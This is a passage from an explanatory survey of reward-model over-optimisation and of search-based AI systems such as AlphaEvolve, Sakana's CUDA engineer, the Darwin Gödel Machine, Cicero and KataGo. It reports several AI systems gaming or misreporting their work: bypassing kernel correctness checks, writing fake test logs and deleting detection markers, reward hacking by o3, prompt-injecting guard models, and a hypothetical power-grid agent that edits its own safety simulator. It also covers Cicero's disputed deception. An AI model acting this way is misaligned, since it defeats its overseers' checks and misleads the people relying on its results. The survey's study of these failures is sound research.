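Measuring over-optimisation with real people is expensive because someone has to judge the answers at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model, which is an evaluator trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

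The study optimised answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. This is about the simplest possible hybrid system. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly on the proxy, which moves the search into training. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

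To describe the curves they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised distribution of answers. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The gain in gold score was

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d).

Here α is the benefit from optimising and β is how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n performs best at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and loses the whole gain by d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

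Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same as a smaller model's.

### Explicit search compared with training

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to judge whether best-of-n is more dangerous than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n looks more dangerous on that measure because its gold score rises and falls much sooner. Reinforcement learning changes many things about a model's answers that have no effect on the score, and all of them add to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher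 peak gold score.

This is fairly good evidence that learned evaluators can be exploited without a hand-written search attached to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem even without an explicit evaluator. It studied direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements, used in place of the gold score, showed the same rise and fall, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well.

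Best-of-n is also a weak form of search. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 to the KL divergence, since every sample comes from the same unchanged language model. A planner that improves its candidates over several rounds, or follows the evaluator's gradient, can reach far more unusual candidates with the same number of evaluations. The experiment doesn't show how such planners compare with training. It does suggest that explicit search has one practical advantage, since an operator can lower n later, whereas over-optimisation during training remains in the weights.

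### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. This resembles the example of familiar and unfamiliar plans, except that the errors are systematic and the search can keep moving in the direction that the proxy overrates. Random noise alone can't explain the fall, because if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

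Heavy tails don't seem to be responsible either. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for texts with extreme scores, using an optimisation method designed for attacking language models. The best text they found scored only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and the language model would almost never have written it. They conclude that today's errors are probably light-tailed but related to the true value, so features that earn an undeserved score also tend to make the answer worse. They did not search all possible texts, and they expect that future evaluators could have heavier tails, since many real quantities do.

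The OpenAI experiment's results look too favourable because it measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, while real labels also differ from what people want. For example, a labeller may approve an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator on purpose, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

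### How far can a search safely go?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the ideal number of samples depends on the quality of the evaluator. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on answers the language model normally gives, and let C measure how rarely the language model produces the kind of answer one is hoping for. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the hoped-for quality is at most about

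C / N + √(N ε²),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term shrinks with N because more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows because more samples also turn up more of the evaluator's mistakes.

An evaluator with ε = 0.01 is very accurate on average. If C = 10, the expression is about 1 with 10 samples, which gives no guarantee, then falls to about 0.19 with roughly 160 samples and returns to 1 with 10,000. An evaluator can have an average error this small and still be completely wrong about one answer in 10,000. Someone who reads a single answer will almost never see that mistake, but a search through 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding it and will return it if it has the top score. Huang and colleagues proved that a loss of this size does occur for some problems, so the second term is not just an artefact of a cautious proof.

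The same search was also tested with four different evaluators. The language model Phi-3-Mini wrote 8,192 answers to each problem, and the program returned the one with the highest score. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single answer from the model.

| Evaluator | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
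| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The MMLU and MATH figures are uncertain by around 4 to 6 points, so the drop on MMLU could be chance, but the differences between evaluators are still large. The same search made the model worse at school mathematics with the weakest evaluator and clearly better with the two largest. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter evaluator did much better than the 7-billion one, so size is only a rough guide. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious selection rule, a type of remedy covered later under limiting planners.

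Better evaluators need more data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much that data buys. They treat answers as having normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. Someone trains the evaluator on M comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to the question being asked. If K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain over the original model is at most

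σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, because no method can pick out the best answers without information about them. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation has no more information to use and may only exploit errors. Best-of-n has a K of roughly ln n, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. If every comparison is relevant, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 37%.

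To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the OpenAI design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for M itself. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which again suggests that the evaluator's information sets the limit regardless of the optimisation method.

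### Planning with a world model

Even if a planner's evaluator scores outcomes perfectly, the planner can also go wrong because its learned world model predicts an outcome that won't happen. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. It gives the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path because it is short, and the robot may be unable to stop by the time the obstacle comes into view.

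The same arithmetic applies to world models as to evaluators. Meta's robot planner V-JEPA 2 examined 8,000 candidate actions for each step. If a world model wrongly predicted a perfect result for one action in a thousand, a robot acting at random would rarely encounter the fault. A planner that drew 8,000 independent candidates would almost certainly find at least one such action and choose it over actions correctly predicted to have merely good results. V-JEPA 2's later rounds concentrate on the candidates that scored best earlier, which should make such an error easier to find once a candidate comes near it. The fault would barely affect the results of a test of average prediction accuracy. Wang and colleagues accordingly argue that accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe.

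MOPO (2020) directly tested whether optimisation exploits errors in a learned model. It trained a world model on a fixed set of recordings from simulated robots, then trained a policy inside that model. When a penalty for the model's uncertainty was subtracted from the predicted rewards, the policy generally did better in the real simulator than one trained without the penalty. This suggests that optimisation had been exploiting regions where the model was unreliable, since penalising those regions should otherwise have brought little benefit. However, MOPO optimises during training, so it is only indirect evidence about planners that search at run time.

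Replanning after every action, as V-JEPA 2 does, limits how far prediction errors can build up. It helps less when the first mistaken action does the damage.

Errors in a learned evaluator can be exploited even when the world model is exact. KataGo, a Go program built along the lines of AlphaZero, knows the rules and so predicts positions perfectly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an opponent program trained to beat it with less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Deeper search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo ran up to 10 million simulations. Although an adversary exploited the evaluator here, rather than KataGo's own search, the result shows that averaging over a huge tree doesn't cancel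 errors that occur throughout the tree. Silver and colleagues' argument for averaging in AlphaZero applies best to independent errors.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which a planner can go wrong even if its predictions are perfect. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by controlling the vault's doors and machinery, and a camera films the diamond. A learned predictor predicts what the camera will show during a proposed sequence of actions. A search tries many sequences, and people approve the one whose predicted video looks best, with the diamond appearing safely in its place at the end.

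Some action sequences produce a video of the diamond in place by keeping thieves out. Others might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video is accurate in both cases and looks equally good. The score depends only on the video, so the search has no basis for preferring the sequences that protect the diamond. If the fake is easier to arrange than a real defence, or produces a slightly clearer picture, the search will select it.

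The SmartVault planner tries action sequences and ranks the predicted videos, so tampering with the camera can rank highest if the sequences include it. The planner doesn't need to have control of the camera as a goal, unlike the agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's camera example. Improving the predictor makes this problem worse, because a predictor that accurately models screens and lenses can predict the results of more elaborate tricks. More cameras make tampering harder, but a stronger search may find a way to falsify every video.

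The predictor may well represent internally that the diamond has gone, since it needs this information to predict how the scene will develop. The researchers therefore ask whether one could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply correct training answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that draws on the predictor's internal representation gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video deceives people, and then nobody can supply the right label. More labels of the same kind therefore won't show which reporter the training has produced.

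This makes the SmartVault a harder case than the ones Gao and colleagues measured, because the people watching the vault would see only excellent results, whereas the researchers could see the gold score fall.

### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also fail even when every score and prediction is exact, because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people care about, where the machine's objective includes only some of them. People always want more of every attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

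Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D, and limits on attention and screen space require A² + B² + C² + D² to be at most 100. The designers include only A and B in the objective, because C and D are harder to measure.

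Suppose utility is the sum of four attributes, but the system's objective counts only A and B. A and B start at 2, C and D start at 6, and none can go below 0, so utility starts at 16. The system first uses spare resources to raise A and B without lowering C or D. It then takes resources from C and D, which at first also raises utility because A and B had too few. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues because its objective is only at 10 and can still rise. It stops when A and B are about 7.1 and C and D are 0. Its objective is then at its maximum of 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

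The curve has the same shape as the one in the OpenAI experiment, although this model has no random errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Their second theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no amount of the measured attributes can make up for an unlimited loss of the others. Under this assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation will push utility below any given level.

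The proof assumes that nobody changes the objective and that the machine keeps going until it can't improve its score. In the recommendation example, someone who stopped it at the peak would have gained 4. The size of the loss also depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. With a floor of 0, the community ends up slightly worse off than before. A catastrophe requires an omitted attribute that can fall disastrously low, such as the safety of a power grid, and a machine with enough influence to push it there.

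### From a bad score to a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm, and designers can usually change the objective once they notice. The paper concludes that three conditions must combine for a flawed objective to cause a catastrophe: the objective is fixed and scores outcomes, it contains too little information about what people want, and the agent is capable enough to bring about almost whatever outcome scores highest.

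The danger depends on the agent's ability. In the paper's model, random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network would fall over and lie there. But a superintelligent robot told to maximise the output of a random network would rearrange the world to increase that output, and hardly any such arrangement would be good for people.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the agent can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The designer has to describe enough safe outcomes for at least one to be attainable. If 1% of outcomes are safe, any given outcome is attainable one time in a billion, and we want a safe result at least half the time, the formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 billion bits.

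That would fit in a file of roughly 300 megabytes, so it isn't obviously unattainable. But a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take over two billion comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. The weakest part of the argument is the independence assumption, which implies that an agent can't learn anything about the next flood from learning that one flood is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of groups could still be enormous. But learned models do generalise across situations, and nobody has measured how far this reduces the requirement. The theorem defines the danger precisely but doesn't establish that real objectives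 fall short of the requirement.

A hybrid that plans at run time against a fixed evaluator closely fits the theorem's assumptions. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their conclusions extend to trained models that do not explicitly optimise anything after deployment. They also prove that if the agent's ability is suitably limited, even a poor objective can produce better results than doing nothing. This agrees with the early, rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

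One practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. A weaker agent would not have found these changes, and an agent without permission to edit the simulator could not have made all of them. An engineer reviewing the changes might have rejected them. If neither the agent's own limits nor a reviewer stops it, its score improves until the grid suffers a major blackout. Engineers could then correct the objective, but the damage would already have happened.

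## What have real hybrid systems done?

Nobody has reported a hybrid system causing a catastrophe. But several have scored well by exploiting flaws in their evaluators, and researchers disagree about whether another deceived people. There is also good evidence that search can correct a learned model's mistakes. Most of what we know comes from five systems.

| System | Learned model | Explicit optimiser | Evaluator |
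| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve (mathematics and code) | Language models that rewrite programs | Evolutionary algorithm that builds on high-scoring programs | A program, usually written by the user, that runs and scores each candidate |
| AI CUDA Engineer (fast code for graphics chips) | Several language models | Evolutionary search over versions of the code | A test of the code's output and speed |
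| Darwin Gödel Machine (coding agents) | A language model with fixed weights | A rule that picks agents from an archive for modification | Scores on coding benchmarks |
| Cicero (the board game Diplomacy) | A language model, plus networks that predict moves | A planner that chooses moves | A learned estimate of how good a position is |
| KataGo (Go) | A network that suggests moves | Monte Carlo tree search | The network's estimates, and the rules at the end of a game |

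### AlphaEvolve

For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, after the mathematicians advised it to look for near-symmetrical arrangements with most points close to the edge. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), its earlier successes include better ways to multiply matrices of complex numbers and a new lower bound for a kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one.

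The grid result is easy to trust because a short program can check every triangle. Other evaluators had flaws that the search exploited, which the mathematicians call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks it only at certain points. The search can then find a function that is positive at all of those points and negative in between. The evaluator is ordinary code that runs as written, so the mistake is in its rule and not in a learned model.

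The tests can also omit cases the program is meant to handle. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the fewest rectangles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and column. The mathematicians asked for a program that worked for every n but scored it only on values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found an optimal construction for all such n, but the program they examined gave inconsistent results for other sizes.

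In two further experiments, the evaluator contained language models. One used a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards, and three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

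AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap models mishandled questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The search then tried prompt injection, which means writing text that makes a language model abandon its instructions. The winning question, which earned the full $110, included a system override that ordered the guard to tell the truth. In a similar game, programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a language model that had access to it. The best programs specialised in tricking the model into revealing the answer. The mathematicians stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply, although the model still often answered wrongly.

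Setting up a mathematics problem usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve, describes them working for many months to discover the unstated constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Many of these details emerged only once the experiments were running. This suggests that a search can help people notice gaps in their objective, provided they can inspect its bad answers before anyone acts on them.

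### The AI CUDA Engineer and its successors

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, for operations used in neural networks. Language models translated each operation from PyTorch, a standard software library, into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and then proposed faster versions. An evaluator checked that each kernel's output matched PyTorch's and measured its speed. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was at least 50 times.

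Some of these results were false. A Twitter user examined the kernels and noticed that some had avoided the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, describes a common trick of this kind. The kernel does no work, so it is extremely fast. The evaluator looks for the kernel's output in reused memory, and if the reference program's correct answer is still there, the kernel passes.

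A later paper from Sakana's researchers, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. This fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws, which removed about three-quarters of the apparent gain. Individual cheating kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch. This fits the earlier point about heavy-tailed errors. The chip limits how fast a genuine kernel can run, but a fake one can appear to run at almost any speed, so the highest scores are the least trustworthy.

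*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a detector that catches cheats by flagging any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than the calculated physical limit. A language model also reviews the code, because a cheating kernel's measured speed may be believable. Agents got up to 40 attempts at each problem. Once one attempt had gamed the test, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit, and the researchers had to label inherited gaming separately from original gaming. A search that learns from its best candidates can therefore spread a single exploit to many later candidates.

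The problem hasn't gone away with better models. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), checks rejected 589 of the kernels that agents submitted (14.5%). The most common trick, used in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 replaced the functions that measured their running time, and 67 saved the correct output during the accuracy check and replayed it during the speed test. Developers in this field now seem to plan for cheating. A comparison of kernel-writing systems in *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026) lists defences such as repeated searches for new hacks, strict audits and rules enforced by people.

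### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves coding agents by rewriting the software around their language model, such as the tools for editing files. The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. At each step, a fixed rule picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agents can't change the language model's weights or the rule that selects them.

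After 80 steps, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made up of real faults in software projects. A separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These improvements were probably genuine, because they carried over to other settings, and a trick that exploited one test would be unlikely to transfer so well. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. One change the system discovered was to make several attempts at a problem and let a language model choose the best, so the search had added a small optimiser to the agent.

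In a separate, less successful experiment, the researchers asked the system to reduce false claims about testing. Some agents had falsely claimed to have run tests and had written fake logs in which the tests passed. The researchers scored the agents with a function that checked their logs for certain markers. Sakana, which took part in the project, reported that some agents removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. The function then detected no false claims and scored them as successful.

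Unlike in the false speed-ups, the agents here altered the evidence the evaluator depended on. This resembles the earlier example of the power-grid agent that could edit its own safety simulator. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest making part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it. They ran their agents in isolated environments and recorded every change, so such edits can be traced. They say they found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but agents can remove the markers without malice because the selection rule favours any change that raises the score.

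Later systems have gone further in the same direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents partly by how productive their descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A developer can't fully test the final version of Live-SWE-Agent beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the task is under way.

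### Did Cicero deceive people?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Breaking promises is part of the game. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, Meta's program for playing it. Cicero's planner predicts the other players' moves, taking their messages into account, and looks for moves that lead to good positions while staying fairly close to how people play. A language model then writes messages that fit the planned moves. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

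Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. The researchers based its messages on the moves it intended to make, and said this favoured honesty even though it could give away its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed Meta's description in *AI Deception* (2023), citing the game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It next told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that England believed it.

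Some broken promises have an innocent explanation. Cicero's planner keeps recalculating, so Cicero may announce a move it plans to make and later find a better one. The player who was promised support still suffers, but Cicero wasn't lying when it made the promise. Park and colleagues argue that this can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. That seems right, at least if deception means causing false beliefs that help one to win, regardless of what happens inside the program.

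It's less clear that the planner was to blame. The language model had learned from games between people, who also mislead each other, and it could produce falsehoods with no strategic purpose. After a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), a later study of about two dozen games with people, concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The case does show that tying messages to a planner's current intentions doesn't guarantee honesty. The planner chose moves for their effect on the game, and the honesty of Cicero's messages depended on a separate part of the design.

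### Does deeper search repair KataGo's blind spots?

KataGo is an unusually clear test of whether search can correct a learned model, because the same network can play with any amount of search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained the program mentioned earlier that beat KataGo. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

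KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives the attacker's win rate and the number of simulations KataGo ran per move.

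| Network under attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original KataGo | 100% (no search), 97% (4,096) | 82% (1 million), 72% (10 million) |
| Trained on ring positions, 2023 | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| Trained on ring positions, 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of training, new attacker | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of training, final-round attacker | – | 42% (65,536) |
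| Transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

More search helped KataGo wherever the table gives more than one search budget, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. With the original network, the attacker still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. That result comes from only 50 games, so the win rate could be off by more than ten percentage points. After nine rounds of training, eight times as much search cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%.

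A likely explanation is that search helps when the network misjudges the current position but correctly judges some of the positions that follow. The search can then find the danger in those later positions and correct the evaluation of the current one. If the network is wrong throughout the tree, the search must reach the actual capture of the ring, which may be too many moves away. The nine rounds of training seem to have moved KataGo closer to the first case. With at least 16 simulations per move, each newly trained version usually beat the attackers it had trained against, although it still lost many games with almost no search. But the training didn't protect it against every new attacker, as the 42% in the table shows.

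KataGo's search could also correct the network's mistakes. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a longer search could eventually replace a wrong estimate with the true result. In the kernel-writing systems, the test score was final even when the system had cheated the test, so a longer search couldn't correct it and gave the system more chances to find another cheat.

### Agents without a hand-written optimiser

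Language-model agents with no search algorithm attached also exploit their evaluators. METR, which tests AI systems, counted such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might arise because the agent could see the scoring code on RE-Bench. When METR asked it to write a faster kernel, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead of computing it, which is close to what happened with Sakana's system.

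Training can produce similar behaviour. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. The model sometimes copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace, which counted as a correct answer with a speed-up of exactly 1. In other cases, it wrote a faulty kernel and added code to run the PyTorch version if the kernel failed. The developers then stopped rewarding such answers.

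These cases show that reward hacking can occur without a hand-written optimiser, but not whether adding one makes it more common. The rates from METR and *SOL-ExecBench* come from different models, tasks and definitions of cheating, and o3's rate varied about fortyfold between two sets of tasks. The reported speed-ups were much larger for Sakana's evolutionary system than for Kevin on the same 200 tasks, and Lange and colleagues attribute Sakana's speed-ups largely to loopholes. But the two systems used different language models, and Kevin's developers had already blocked some of the hacks they had found.

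Even with identical models, the rates would need careful interpretation, because METR counted every attempt, whereas a search usually returns only its highest-scoring candidate. If a model rarely cheats, a search that compares enough attempts can still select one that cheated. A fair test would use the same model, tasks and evaluator, change only the amount of search, and have people check the winning answers. The KataGo experiments come closest, but they measure resistance to an opponent and use an exact objective.

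The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about how severe failures could become if much more capable hybrids controlled things that matter. The systems in the record played board games, solved puzzles or wrote code that people could test, and the main harms were misleading results and wasted work. Hybrids of this kind may not yet be common outside research, either. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation of their design, even counting simple adjustments to prompts.

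## How much does explicit search add to a system's abilities?

Adding search to an existing model can raise its abilities without changing its weights. This matters because developers often judge whether a model is safe to release by testing what it can do, and someone could add search after the release. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software once in a thousand attempts. A test that asks the model once will almost certainly miss this ability, but someone who runs 3,000 independent attempts, with a program that recognises when an attack has worked, has a 95% chance of getting a working attack.

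Ability also affects how much damage a flawed objective can do, as in the power-grid example. Greater ability prevents some accidents, as when a longer search saves KataGo from a blunder. But if a system is harmless only because it can't carry out a dangerous plan, greater ability can make it dangerous.

### Board games with and without search

Games give the cleanest measurements because the same network can play with or without search. Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, in which only differences matter. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent in games between them.

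The classic result comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (DeepMind, 2017) rated it 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when it played its network's preferred move without searching. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same design. Both used 400 simulations per move when searching. The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, so only ratings in the same row can be compared.

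| Program | Network's preferred move | Move with the best-valued result | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, the program tries each legal move, has the value network rate the resulting position and plays the move with the best rating. This is already a very small explicit optimiser, though people usually call it playing without search. A full tree search adds another 440 to 480 points.

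Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of what search provides a network could learn in advance. They took 10 million human chess games and used Stockfish, an engine that searches, to estimate the value of every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to predict the estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

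The network did less well against other programs. It scored 2,299 in the tournament, below AlphaZero with search (2,470) and well below the version of Stockfish used to train it (2,711). Increasing its size from 136 million to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that they could not fully reproduce Stockfish's search in a network of this kind, and that more scale might not be enough. The network's strength also depended on search, because Stockfish had searched ahead to produce the training data.

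### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, saved them at various stages of training, and had them play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

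Training and search require very different amounts of computation. Suppose training a network takes a million units and each move takes one. Training ten times as much would take 9 million more units, while searching fifteen times as much would take 14 more units per move. Search then takes less computation for the same gain in strength if fewer than about 640,000 moves are needed. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer to train more, while someone who has downloaded or stolen a model and wants a few very good answers would do better to search.

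Jones was surprised that training and search were so easy to exchange, and suggested that this is because search has to solve only the current problem, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. The exchange has limits, though, since in Jones's results each network's strength levelled off as its search tree grew.

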